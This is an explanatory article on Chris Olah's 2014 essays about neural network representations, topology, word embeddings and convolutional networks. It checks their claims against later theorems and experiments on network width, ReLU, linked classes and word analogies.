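# Chris Olah's 2014 essays on neural network representations and topology

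## What are the 2014 essays, and who read them?

In 2014 Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, published three essays on his personal blog about how artificial neural networks work. A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* appeared on April 6, *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* on July 7, and *Conv Nets: A Modular Perspective* also in July. The essays cover topology, language and images respectively, and all three discuss how a network transforms its data to produce an answer.

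### Neurons, layers and representations

A neural network works on numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the two coordinates of a point on a plane. Its basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. Olah's main example in the topology essay is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat further out, so tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. Training adjusts the weights and biases, over many examples with known answers, until the network makes fewer mistakes.

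Neurons that receive the same inputs form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. The number of neurons in a layer is its width. The layer computes tanh(Wx+b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a grid of weights with one row per neuron, and b is the list of biases. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah splits this formula into three steps. Multiplying by W stretches, turns or skews the space in which the data lie, adding b shifts it, and applying tanh to each coordinate squashes it.

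A layer outputs one number per neuron, and that list of numbers is the layer's representation of the input. If the layer has two neurons, every input becomes a point on a plane, so one can draw the whole dataset as the layer represents it.

The last step of a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) is much cruder than the rest. It draws one straight line through the final representation, or a plane or hyperplane in higher dimensions, and puts everything on one side into one class. Two classes are linearly separable if such a boundary can divide them without error. Olah's first example is a pair of curves on a plane. A network with no hidden layer can only try to divide them with a straight line. A network with a hidden layer first transforms the curves into a new representation, where a straight line can separate them.

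A reader can check a smaller case by hand. Put three points on the diagonal of a plane, a red one at (0, 0) and blue ones at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). No line has the red point on one side and both blue points on the other, because the red point lies directly between them. Now send all three through a layer of two neurons. One neuron reads only the first coordinate and adds 1, while the other reads only the second coordinate and subtracts 1. (In the notation above, W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is (1, −1).)

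| Point | Class | After adding b | After tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | blue | (−1, −3) | (−0.76, −0.995) |
| (0, 0) | red | (1, −1) | (0.76, −0.76) |
| (2, 2) | blue | (3, 1) | (0.995, 0.76) |

The red point has moved off the line between the blue ones, and the classes are now linearly separable. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives about 1.52 for the red point and 0.23 for each blue point, so any cut-off between those values separates the classes. This depends on the bend from tanh, because multiplying by any weights and adding any biases would still leave the red point exactly halfway between the blue ones.

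### Three essays from one year

Deep networks, which have many layers, had dominated image recognition since a breakthrough in 2012, and by 2014 they were beginning to dominate speech recognition too. Their success was still poorly explained. Olah complains at the start of the topology essay that it is hard to tell how a well-trained network gets its good results, or what went wrong when a network fails. He opens the language essay by asking why the networks work so well.

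In the topology essay, Olah studied networks with only a few neurons in each layer, small enough to draw completely. He used topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which properties of shapes survive stretching and bending, to argue that such networks are limited in what they can classify. In the language essay, he discussed word embeddings, in which a network learns to assign a vector (a list of numbers) to each word, and argued that networks succeed because better ways of representing data emerge from training. The image essay introduces convolutional networks, which use many identical copies of the same neuron, so a neuron that has learned to detect an edge in one place can detect it everywhere. It is the closest of the three to a textbook chapter, and Olah warned readers who already knew deep learning that it would be review.

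Olah does not seem to have planned the essays as a set. He called the topology essay a research project in progress. He wrote that he published the language essay mainly to prepare for a later post on deep learning, type theory and functional programming. The image essay began a separate series on convolutional networks. Readers can see the common question by comparing the essays, though it is least clear in the image essay, much of which is about how the parts of a network fit together.

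Olah presented the emphasis on representations as already common, not as his own discovery. In the language essay he described it as "presently very popular", and in a footnote to the topology essay he pointed to a good deal of recent work. Yet in 2021 he recalled that very few people in his early years at Google were thinking about what went on inside networks, and he named only Matthew Zeiler and Alex Mordvintsev as exceptions. The two statements are compatible if he meant different things by them, since many researchers in 2014 discussed and used learned representations, but far fewer tried to find out how a trained network produced its answers. Still, the second statement is a recollection from years later, by someone who had built a career on the neglected problem.

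### Olah's position in 2014

Olah had no university degree. He described his path into neural networks in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, the second of two 2021 podcast interviews with 80,000 Hours. He had left university to support an acquaintance through a criminal trial, which ended in acquittal. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 and two years to work on whatever he liked. He spent about a year on 3D printers. Then Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran a seminar series in Toronto to practise the material, and Olah switched to neural networks. Olah said Nielsen treated him basically like a graduate student for six months or a year.

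Olah started writing to laboratories and giving talks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted him as a doctoral student, but he did not take up the place. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, then a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years, and he spent much of it writing blog posts and trying to visualise what networks were doing, with methods that, by his own account, often did not work very well.

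Olah used the blog for unfinished work as well as explanations. He closes the topology essay by calling it an "experiment in doing research openly", asks for comments, and invites corrections through GitHub, a site where programmers share and amend code. The essay includes open questions, an admission that he knew very little about knot theory, and an experiment with an alternative output layer that did worse than the ordinary kind. In the language essay, he reports that researchers in linguistics and language processing had criticised the conclusions people drew from results like these. He did not feel qualified to explain their view, so he asked someone who shared it to do so in the comments.

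The acknowledgments give some idea of who commented on the essays. In the topology essay, Olah thanks Bengio, Nielsen, Dario Amodei, Eliana Lorch, Jacob Steinhardt and Tamsyn Waterhouse. He thanks Bengio, Nielsen, Lorch and Steinhardt again in the language essay, along with Laura Ball and Rob Gilson, and he thanks Lorch, Aaron Courville and Sebastian Zany in the image essay. Amodei's name stands out most now because he went on to lead Anthropic, but at the time of the fellowship he was a graduate student and a friend of Olah's, and Nielsen was Olah's mentor. The acknowledgments are good evidence that Olah, then a blogger without a degree, had expert readers, but they do little to show that those readers agreed with him.

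Asked in 2021 what others could learn from his career, Olah said that many of his early contributions to machine learning were essentially helpful illustrations of complicated ideas. He was not exceptionally good at art or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but he thought that "very plausibly, for a while", nobody in the world was better at the combination. He reasoned that society trains people for single, recognised skills, so very few people have useful combinations of them. He also insisted that the drawings were a contribution to machine learning itself, because he made them for people in the field and they were useful there.

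Olah thinks that reaching the frontier of a science often takes a long time because the material is badly explained. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the episode, an author might need weeks to improve an explanation, but the result could save thousands of students a day each. Good explanations plausibly helped Olah's own rise, but they don't fully account for it. He traces the Google internship to a talk and the place with Bengio to an email that took about a week to write, and he adds that the field was easier to get into because it was small and growing fast.

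### Readers, courses and tools

The largest readership figure comes from Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours presenter, who said in 2021 that Olah's blog had attracted millions of readers. That figure covers the whole blog, which Olah kept adding to after July 2014, so it is weak evidence of how many people read these three essays.

Someone posted the topology essay in 2014 on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on links and discuss them. The user signa11 posted it again on July 1, 2015, and that post received 98 points and seven comments. Two commenters praised the essay as an explanation of how networks classify things. Another doubted that the topological obstacles mattered, arguing that adding dimensions makes the problem trivial. A fourth was glad to see the essay again because they had bookmarked it the first time and never gone back to read it, so counts of votes or links may include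 people who didn't read it.

People were still discussing the essay a decade later. On May 20, 2025, a post called *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* drew 130 comments on the same forum, and Olah commented that the post's starting point was his 2014 essay. One commenter remembered his posts as inspiring, "with very poetic ideas". Another had been "super excited" by the essay but had since seen its insight "go exactly nowhere".

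The language essay got a more technical response within eight days. In *More Distributed Vectors* (2014), a researcher working on word vectors called it "quite good" but objected that it helped spread a confusion. The researcher argued that representing words as vectors does not require deep learning, and that the trend was towards simpler networks that train faster on more text. The researcher had an interest in the matter, since their group was building word vectors by adding up random ones, without training a neural network. Still, Olah had asked for this kind of criticism.

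The site Jobbole also published a full Chinese translation of the language essay by XiaoxiaoLi, *深度学习、自然语言处理和表征方法*, and a blogger called ZH奶酪 wrote reading notes that link to it and praise the essay as easy to follow. These audiences may have been small, since a copy of the translation that another blogger posted in December 2017 shows 806 views. A garbled 2017 English version of *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* reads as if someone had translated the essay into another language and back.

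Teachers used the essays too, mostly as supplementary reading. The notes for a machine learning course at Northeastern University in Boston include a copy of *Conv Nets*. In winter 2017/18, the course *Introduction to Deep Learning* offered the topology essay as optional reading on manifolds (shapes, such as curves and surfaces, that look flat at close range). In January 2016, a catalogue of teaching materials at Saarland University added Olah's *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* as a basic tutorial for linguists and other humanists, with no prerequisites. The entry says the essay explains why recurrent neural networks work so well, but the essay discusses recursive networks, a different design that combines words according to a sentence's grammatical structure, and gives them only one section. A listing like this shows that someone thought the essay useful, but not that students read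 it or that whoever wrote the entry had read it closely.

The strongest evidence that the essays affected later work comes from toolmakers who credited them. TensorFlow Playground is a web page where anyone can build a small network and watch it learn to separate coloured dots. Its credits, in TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, describe it as a continuation of earlier work, "most notably" Andrej Karpathy's ConvNetJS demo and "Chris Olah's articles about neural networks". In their paper on the Playground, *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) call Olah's essays "elegant" and say that the essays' success inspired them. They cite the blog as a whole, but their description of a viewer watching a simple classifier transform space as it trains matches the topology essay. *TensorFlow.js*, a paper about a library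 for running machine learning in web browsers, cites the topology essay by name and groups it with the Playground as visualisations that have been popular for teaching basic concepts, though it gives no numbers.

This calls for some caution, because Smilkov and colleagues, who made the Playground, worked with Olah at Google and credited Karpathy as well as him. Their pictures also work differently from his. Olah redraws the data in the coordinates of the hidden layer, so that the viewer sees the points move, while Smilkov and colleagues leave the points in place and colour the plane behind them to show how strongly each neuron responds at every position. They themselves point to a more general resemblance, which is that they, like Olah and Karpathy, put a running network in a browser for people to watch.

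## What does the topology essay prove, and does it hold up?

Olah's main claim in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* is that a narrow network can't classify some datasets correctly, however many layers it has. The proof relies on the fact that a tanh layer is a homeomorphism if it has as many neurons as inputs and its weight matrix W is non-singular, meaning that W doesn't flatten the space onto fewer dimensions. A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one transformation whose inverse is also continuous. It can stretch and bend a shape, but it can't tear the shape or glue parts of it together.

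Olah checks the layer's three steps in turn. Multiplying by a non-singular W is continuous, and so is multiplying by the inverse matrix, which undoes it. The same holds for adding b and then subtracting it. Tanh is continuous and always increasing, so each output comes from exactly one input, and the inverse is continuous too. (The layer shrinks the whole space into a box with sides from −1 to 1, so Olah warns the reader to be careful about domain and range.) A chain of homeomorphisms is itself a homeomorphism, so stacking more of these layers doesn't help.

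The proof also works for sigmoid and softplus, two other smooth rising curves. It does not work for ReLU, a very common activation function, because ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which makes the original number impossible to recover.

### A disk inside a ring

In Olah's main example, class A is the disk of points less than 1/3 from the origin, and class B is the ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from the origin. Olah claims that no network can classify this dataset perfectly unless some layer has at least three neurons.

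In a network with two neurons in every layer, if every W is non-singular, the transformed ring still encloses the transformed disk. Any straight line through a disk point crosses the ring on both sides of it, so the point lies between two ring points, and no straight boundary can separate it from both. If some W is singular, that layer flattens the plane along some direction, sending each line in that direction to a single point. The line through a disk point in that direction also crosses the ring, so a disk point and a ring point get the same representation, and no later layer can separate them.

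With a third neuron, the network can lift the disk out of the plane of the ring. Olah let training find the weights, but one can also choose them by hand. Suppose the three neurons take the input's components along directions 120 degrees apart, each with a bias of 0.66. Their outputs then sum to about 1.67 at the edge of the disk, more inside it, and at most about 1.51 on the ring, so the plane where the sum equals 1.6 separates the classes.

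Olah also trained a network with two hidden neurons on this dataset, and it reached 80% accuracy. He does not give the class balance, so the figure is hard to interpret. If he sampled points evenly by area, the ring would hold 83% of them, and a network that always answered "ring" would have done better. If he used equal numbers from each class, 80% is well above chance.

A one-dimensional version can be checked with a calculator. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of the intervals from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A layer with one neuron keeps the points of the line in order (or reverses them all), so A stays between the two halves of B. Olah's solution has two hidden neurons, one that switches on near −1/2 and one near 1/2, for example tanh(10(x + 1/2)) and tanh(10(x − 1/2)). The first minus the second is about 1.93 at x = 1/3 and 0.07 at x = 2/3, with the same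 values at −1/3 and −2/3, so a threshold of 1 separates the classes. In the plane of the two neurons' outputs, the line becomes a bent curve with A near the corner.

### From toy shapes to tangled data

Olah connects these examples to real data through the manifold hypothesis, the claim that natural data lie on or near manifolds of far lower dimension than the space that contains them. If someone slowly slides an object across a photograph or changes the lighting, the image traces a continuous curve through the space of possible images. Olah cites as experimental evidence the finding by Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues that small patches of natural images form a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. On this view, a classifier has to separate tangled manifolds.

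Olah doubts that the manifold of cat images completely surrounds the manifold of dog images, but he finds it more plausible that the two are linked. Two rings joined like links of a chain can be separated in four dimensions but not in three. He writes that such loops "don't seem likely to turn up in real world data", but that higher-dimensional versions might.

For such shapes Olah needs a stronger version of the theorem, in which the layer acts gradually. If the determinant of W is positive, a continuous path of invertible matrices leads from the identity to W. If it is negative, swapping two neurons makes it positive. One can then add b a little at a time and blend from x to tanh(x). The transformation is a homeomorphism at every moment, so the whole process is what topologists call an ambient isotopy, the formal version of pulling a tangle apart without cutting anything. So if a network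 with three neurons per layer can separate two loops, the loops were never linked. Olah then asks whether the converse holds, that is, whether three neurons per layer can in theory classify every tangle that can be pulled apart.

### Does ReLU escape the limit?

The gap in Olah's proof looked important, because ReLU can merge points and tanh cannot. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020), inspired by Olah's essay, measured how the shape of data changes inside trained networks. It used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces and its holes of each dimension. The datasets included nine disks sitting in the holes of a larger disk, and nine pairs of linked solid rings. In networks that had learned to classify these almost perfectly, the Betti numbers of each class fell from layer to layer, usually until one piece without holes was left. They fell faster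 with ReLU than with tanh, and the loops in the linked rings lasted longest.

In theory, tanh should not have reduced them at all. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the reduction to rounding, because a computer stores tanh of a large number as exactly 1. Squeezing may also contribute, because a hole can't be detected in a finite sample of points once it is narrower than the gaps between them. Classification doesn't require simple shapes, though. In the three-neuron solution above, the ring is still a ring when the plane separates it from the disk. Most of these networks also had 15 or more neurons per layer for inputs of two or three dimensions, so Olah's limit did not apply to them.

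Later proofs show that using ReLU does not remove the limit for narrow networks. *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks* (Yang, 2025) covers networks that are no wider than their input and have an output of lower dimension than the input. It proves that if two classes wrap around each other a nonzero number of times, such a network must give the same output for some point in one class and some point in the other. The result applies to ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero) and sigmoid-type curves. The simplest case extends the disk and ring to any dimension, with the centre of a ball as one class and the surface around it as the other. If the right answer is 0 at the centre and 2 on the surface, the network gives the centre and some surface point the same value, so it is wrong by at least 1 at one of them.

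Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove a similar limit with the linking number, which measures how many times one closed curve winds through another. To compute it, draw both curves on paper with a direction on each, give every crossing between them a sign of +1 or −1, add the signs and halve the total. Two joined rings have a linking number of 1 or −1. The proof follows this number through a network with three neurons per layer:

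- If a plane separates two curves, their linking number is zero, because each curve can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other.
- A non-singular W preserves the number, apart from its sign.
- A rising activation function also preserves it. Slide every point x in a straight line to its new position. If one point starts with a smaller first coordinate than another, it keeps the smaller coordinate until the very end, so points of different curves never meet on the way.
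- A singular W makes linked curves collide. If it didn't, one could slide one curve away along the flattened direction without touching the other, and they would not have been linked.

The number therefore stays nonzero unless the curves collide, and either outcome prevents perfect classification. The same argument works in other dimensions. In the plane, the number is how many times a ring winds around a point, which recovers Olah's disk and ring result and extends it to ReLU.

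The linking number doesn't detect every link. In the Whitehead link, a standard example from knot theory, the signs of the crossings cancel to zero, yet the two loops can't be pulled apart. Ren and Lim leave finer measures to a companion paper. For tanh, Olah's isotopy argument covers this case because it doesn't depend on the linking number, and a small adjustment extends it to ReLU. Suppose a three-neuron ReLU network separated the two loops with a gap between them. One could tilt the flat part of ReLU slightly, and change any singular weight matrix W to a nearby non-singular one, without closing the gap. The adjusted network would be a homeomorphism that separates the loops, which is impossible if they are linked.

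Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, use an adjustment of this kind in their proof, and their results largely answer Olah's question about untangling. They show that leaky-ReLU networks with N neurons per layer can approximate any smooth invertible transformation of N-dimensional space that doesn't mirror it, to any desired accuracy at every point of a bounded region. The proof treats the transformation as a flow, in which points move along smooth paths, and builds on a result by Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Vanilla Feedforward Neural Networks as a Discretization of Dynamical Systems*, that networks of width N can approximate flows in N dimensions.

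Li and colleagues don't discuss tangled loops, but their result applies to them. If two loops can be pulled apart without cutting, some smooth transformation of three-dimensional space puts them on opposite sides of a plane with a gap between them. A network that approximates this transformation to within less than half the gap also separates them. So the answer to Olah's question is yes for leaky ReLU, although the network may need very many layers and training isn't guaranteed to find the weights. The result doesn't settle the question for tanh, which was Olah's main example.

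### Folding

The limit depends on how the layers connect as well as on their width. A residual network, or ResNet, adds each block's input to its output through a "skip connection". Ren and Lim point out that a block of this kind can compute the absolute value of a number using only ReLU:

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x)

For x = −3 this gives −3 + 6 = 3, and for x = 2 it gives 2 + 0 = 2. This folds the line at zero. The proof fails here because folding does not keep points in order.

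It also makes Olah's examples easy. Folding the one-dimensional dataset at zero maps class A to the interval from 0 to 1/3 and both halves of B to the interval from 2/3 to 1, so one neuron is enough. For the disk and ring, folding both coordinates and adding them gives |x| + |y|, which is below 0.48 everywhere on the disk and above 0.66 everywhere on the ring, so a straight line separates them with only two neurons per layer. Olah's claim about "a neural network" in general is therefore too broad as worded, although researchers introduced ResNets only after the essay appeared.

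Some activation functions fold by themselves. For example, GELU dips below zero before it rises. It is standard in transformers, the design behind most language models. Transformers also use attention layers to mix information between positions, and Ren and Lim construct a small one that approximates the same V shape near zero.

They tested plain ReLU networks, GELU networks and ResNets on two thickened, linked rings. Every network had three neurons per layer, and they trained each design from 30 random starting points at each depth. These are the results for three to eight layers:

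| Network | Mean accuracy, by depth | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 63–84% | 92.8% |
| Plain, GELU | 89–91% | 100% |
| ResNet, ReLU | 97–99% | 100% |

Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% at any depth up to 20 layers, and the deepest did little better than guessing. The average in the GELU row is near 90%, so its best run is not typical, and most of these networks did about as well as the best ReLU networks even though they could fold. Ren and Lim report that ResNets reached 100% in at least one run at every depth tested and came close on average.

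### How much does the obstacle cost?

The theorems rule out perfect classification, but not 99.9% accuracy. In 2014, Olah described an "easy way out", in which a network pulls the manifolds apart naively and stretches the tangled part as thin as possible, so it gets only a few points wrong. He suspected this would be a dead end for training, but admitted that arbitrarily good accuracy seemed possible.

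A later theorem supports the admission. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (Cai, 2022) shows that leaky-ReLU networks with only three neurons per layer can approximate any function from three inputs to one output. Here the error is averaged over a region, which is a weaker standard than closeness at every point. Such networks could therefore classify all but a tiny fraction of the points in two thickened, linked rings. Leaky ReLU is a rising function, so Ren and Lim's impossibility theorem also applies to it. The two results are consistent, and together they imply that topology alone does not set a ceiling near 93% and that the number also depends on the solutions found in training.

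The results for width are similar. Hanin and Sellke proved in 2017 that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function if each layer has one more neuron than the input has dimensions, so they can also separate any two classes that don't touch. Ren and Lim tested this on ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions. Mean accuracy was 87.9% with seven neurons per layer and 86.7% with eight, the width at which the topological obstacle disappears in theory. It took 14 neurons per layer to reach 95.4% and 35 to reach 99.6%. If the topological limit were the main difficulty, one would expect accuracy to jump at eight.

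### Olah's proposed layers

Olah was "disenchanted" with standard layers and suggested two replacements. In the first, a layer learns a vector field: it stores an arrow at each of a few fixed points, blends the arrows smoothly in between, and moves the data along them. The essay doesn't specify whether the data should move in one jump or drift continuously. Points that drift along a smooth field never collide, so a continuous flow is a homeomorphism and leaves linked shapes linked. Ren and Lim make this point about neural ODEs, networks that work as continuous flows, and cite experiments by Emilien Dupont and colleagues in which such networks failed on concentric rings until they had extra dimensions. A single large jump, however, can fold space, as a ResNet block does. Olah's layer might still help with spirals, which are hard to unwind but not linked.

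His second proposal replaces the straight boundary with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a point the class of the training examples closest to it. It can therefore separate a disk from a ring around it without transforming the data. Olah trained convolutional networks to 1% error on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then removed the final layer and classified the digits by their nearest neighbours in the last representation. The error fell consistently, by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. He then trained networks for nearest-neighbour classification from the start, judging each example by the others in its batch, with closer ones counting for more. The error rose to between 4% and 5%. He had put very little effort into tuning, so the failure isn't decisive, but the improvement in the first experiment was only 10 to 20 digits in a test set of 10,000.

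### Linked classes in real images

Ren and Lim looked for links in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which they compressed to three before searching for linked loops. They found links between deer and dogs in 10 of 11 runs, but between frogs and ships in only 2. They then trained convolutional networks without skip connections to tell the two classes of a pair apart. The best network with a folding activation function beat the best one without by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs (90.8% against 89.6%), but by only 0.1 points on frogs and ships. The advantage disappeared when the networks had skip connections, as the theory predicts.

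Ren and Lim call this evidence correlational, and it is weak. Deer and dogs look alike, which would make them hard to separate whatever their topology. When they compressed the images in random directions instead, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs of classes, so links are easy to find in a three-dimensional projection of the data. In a similar test on birds and deer, the advantage of folding was largest close to a detected link, at 6.5 percentage points. But only 31 test images were that close, so the gap is about two images.

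A more basic difficulty is that two shapes in d-dimensional space have a linking number only if their dimensions add up to d − 1. Two loops, for example, can link in three dimensions but not in four. In the full space of CIFAR-10 images, the linked parts of two classes would need dimensions that add up to 3,071, while the manifold hypothesis holds that natural data has far fewer dimensions. Olah cites a theorem that n-dimensional manifolds can always be separated in 2n + 2 dimensions, so 50-dimensional classes would need only 102. The manifold hypothesis, which makes the essay's picture attractive, therefore also makes linking an unlikely obstacle, at least in the input.

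Links are more plausible where a network passes its data through a narrow layer, and Ren and Lim recommend folding or skip connections there. Researchers have since found curved manifolds inside language models, but Olah, commenting on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* in 2025, wrote that he had made little progress with topology in a decade of trying.

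## How do the language and image essays explain why networks work?

In *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations*, Olah says networks work because good representations emerge from training. In *Conv Nets*, he adds that they also work because they reuse the same neurons in many places. He supports both explanations with other people's experiments.

### Why universality is not enough

Olah begins the language essay by rejecting universality as an explanation of why networks work, though it is a common one. A network with one hidden layer is universal, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function if the layer has enough neurons. He says this is true mainly because the hidden layer can act as a lookup table, which lists the right answer for every possible input.

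Olah uses perceptrons, simple neurons that output 1 if their weighted total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, to show that a network with one hidden layer can assign any output to each input pattern. Suppose there are three inputs, each 0 or 1. A neuron can detect the pattern (1, 0, 1) with weights of 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, because that pattern gives a total of 2 and the other seven give at most 1. Eight such neurons can detect all eight patterns, and the output neuron can assign either 0 or 1 to each. This construction needs 2ⁿ hidden neurons for n inputs, so a black-and-white image of 5 × 5 pixels would need more than 33 million. Olah adds that networks usually need fewer, because one neuron can respond to several inputs.

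Universality shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will give sensible answers to new inputs. A lookup table, for example, fits its training data perfectly but is useless for new inputs.

### Word vectors as a by-product

Olah's first example of a learned representation comes from a 2011 paper by Léon Bottou. A word embedding, W, assigns each word a vector of perhaps 200 to 500 numbers, which are random at first. The network receives five-word sequences from Wikipedia, half of them broken by swapping one word for a random one, so that "cat sat on the mat" might become "cat sat song the mat". W converts each word to its vector. A second part of the network, R, takes the five vectors and should output 1 for a genuine sequence and 0 for a broken one. Training adjusts W and R together. Detecting broken sequences has little practical use, and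 Olah says the entire point of the task is to learn W.

W is a lookup table with one row of numbers per word, while R has to work out the answer for each sequence. If "red" and "blue" have similar vectors, R will give similar answers for "the wall is red" and "the wall is blue", even if only one of them was in the training data. If each of the five words in a sequence had ten near-equivalents, one example would carry information about 100,000 sequences. Olah describes this gain as exponential in the number of words and refers readers to a 2003 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for more.

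Olah also suggests how similar words end up close together. If the network already classifies "the wall is blue" as valid and is then trained on "the wall is red", moving the vector for "red" towards "blue" reduces its error. On this account, closeness reflects which words can replace each other in a sentence, a looser relation than sharing a meaning. He illustrates this closeness with a map of word vectors by Turian and colleagues (2010), which has numbers in one region and jobs in another, and with lists of nearest neighbours by Collobert and colleagues (2011).

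### Analogies between words

Differences between vectors also seem to encode relations between words:

woman − man ≈ queen − king

In a word embedding, king − man + woman should land close to queen, an example Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported in 2013. Olah explains that the network benefits from encoding gender consistently because "she is the uncle" is more likely to be a broken sequence than a genuine one. He finds it "almost miraculous" that more sophisticated relations follow the same pattern. In a later essay, *Visualizing Representations*, he writes that directions in an embedding seem to have meaning, which is close to what researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis.

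The essay's table of analogies comes from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov et al., 2013). Many of the 30 answers are right, such as "Einstein is to scientist as Picasso is to painter". But the program also answers that Japan is to sushi as France is to tapas, and it gives "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium. Mikolov and colleagues estimate that the table would score about 60% if only exact matches counted. They also barred the program from answering with any of the words in the question, a rule that Olah doesn't mention.

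Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the method without this rule. In 93% of cases the nearest word was the one the program had started from, so king − man + woman would usually return king. Even with the rule, the method can find the right answer without using the analogy. "Dollar" and "dollars" have similar vectors, so a program can often find a plural by picking the singular's nearest neighbour. That shortcut answered 70% of the plural questions correctly, and subtracting the supposed plural vector instead of adding it still answered 45%. Reversing the questions about American cities and their states cut accuracy from 69% to 17%, plausibly because many cities share a state and no single difference vector can fit them all.

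The analogies are still partly real. In the embedding that Linzen examined most closely, the full method scored 60% overall, against 24% for the nearest-neighbour shortcut. Mikolov and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points by averaging the difference over ten word pairs instead of using one, as one would expect if each pair gives a noisy estimate of a shared direction. But Olah's phrase "constant male-female difference vector" is too strong, because the differences are only roughly similar, and much more so for some relations than for others.

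The exclusion rule also affected research on gender bias. According to *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020), a 2016 method for finding biased analogies did not allow input words as answers, which made embeddings look more biased than they were. For example, a program following this rule can't answer "doctor" when asked "he is to doctor as she is to what?"

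Olah doesn't explain why analogies should appear for relations that have little to do with grammar. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from how often words occur near each other. They assume that each word has a set of attributes, such as male or royal, and that each attribute multiplies the chance of meeting a given neighbour independently of the others. As an invented example, suppose that being male doubles the chance of finding "beard" nearby, being female halves it, and being royal multiplies it by 1.5:

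| Word | Frequency of "beard" nearby, relative to chance |
|---|---|
| king | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| queen | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| man | 2 |
| woman | 0.5 |

Suppose "king" appears near a given word four times as often as "queen" does, and "man" four times as often as "woman". The logarithms of the counts then differ by the same amount in both pairs. If the two ratios match for every neighbouring word, king − queen equals man − woman exactly in the table of logarithms, and vectors that summarise the table show the same pattern.

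This also explains an odd finding by Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues in 2020, that analogies still work when every pairing of the words involved, such as king with queen, is removed from the training text. Gender affects how each word combines with the rest of the vocabulary, so the missing pairs hardly matter. Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from word counts for Wikipedia, and accuracy fell only a little. They admit that the model is a great simplification, and it handles words with several meanings, like "bank", poorly.

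### Reusing and sharing representations

Olah next argues that the word embedding W, once learned on one task, can be used for another, an argument that doesn't depend on exact analogies. He quotes Luong and colleagues (2013), who called word representations the "secret sauce" of many language systems, in tasks from parsing sentences to recognising names. *On word embeddings* (Ruder, 2016) gives a practical reason for this reuse. The vectors can be learned from plain text, which is plentiful, and then help with tasks that have few labelled examples.

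The task a network is first trained on matters more than Olah suggests when he writes that "we don't really care" about it. Ruder points out that most networks produce embeddings of limited use outside their own task. Predicting words in ordinary text works well as a first task because it depends on general relations between words.

A single representation can also hold several kinds of data. Olah describes an embedding of English and Mandarin Chinese words, which he credits to Socher and colleagues (2013). Training pulled known translations together, but translations the researchers had not supplied also moved closer to each other. Olah's intuition is that the two languages have a similar "shape", so aligning enough known pairs also aligns the other words.

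A Stanford group did something similar with images and words. They trained a network on eight classes to place each picture near the vector for its label, then tested it on pictures from two new classes. Cats landed in the general area of "dog" and fairly close to "cat", and trucks landed near "truck" and "automobile". Frome and colleagues (2013) at Google used 1,000 classes, and Norouzi and colleagues (2014) followed with a variation. These networks placed pictures in the right general area but often missed the exact word, so they could tell new classes apart only if the classes were fairly different. Olah thought, though he gives no experiment to show it, that much stronger results should be possible by using the differences between vectors as well as their closeness. For example, a network that has learned to recognise queens and beards might recognise a king without having been trained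 on any.

### From words to phrases

The five-word network can only take five words, so Olah also describes recursive networks, which handle sentences of any length by repeatedly using an "association module" to merge two vectors into one. For "the cat sat on the mat", the module first merges "the" with "cat" and "the" with "mat". It then merges "on" with "the mat", "sat" with "on the mat", and finally "the cat" with "sat on the mat", which produces one vector for the whole sentence. Socher and colleagues (2013) used such a network to judge whether sentences were positive or negative.

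Merging word vectors to represent a phrase can be difficult. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of "Air Canada", whose meaning one can't easily get by combining "air" and "Canada". Their solution was to find such phrases in the text and learn a vector for each. Olah described turning a sentence vector back into a sentence as "Very very difficult". The best progress he could report was a model by Cho and colleagues (2014) that encoded short English phrases and decoded them into French.

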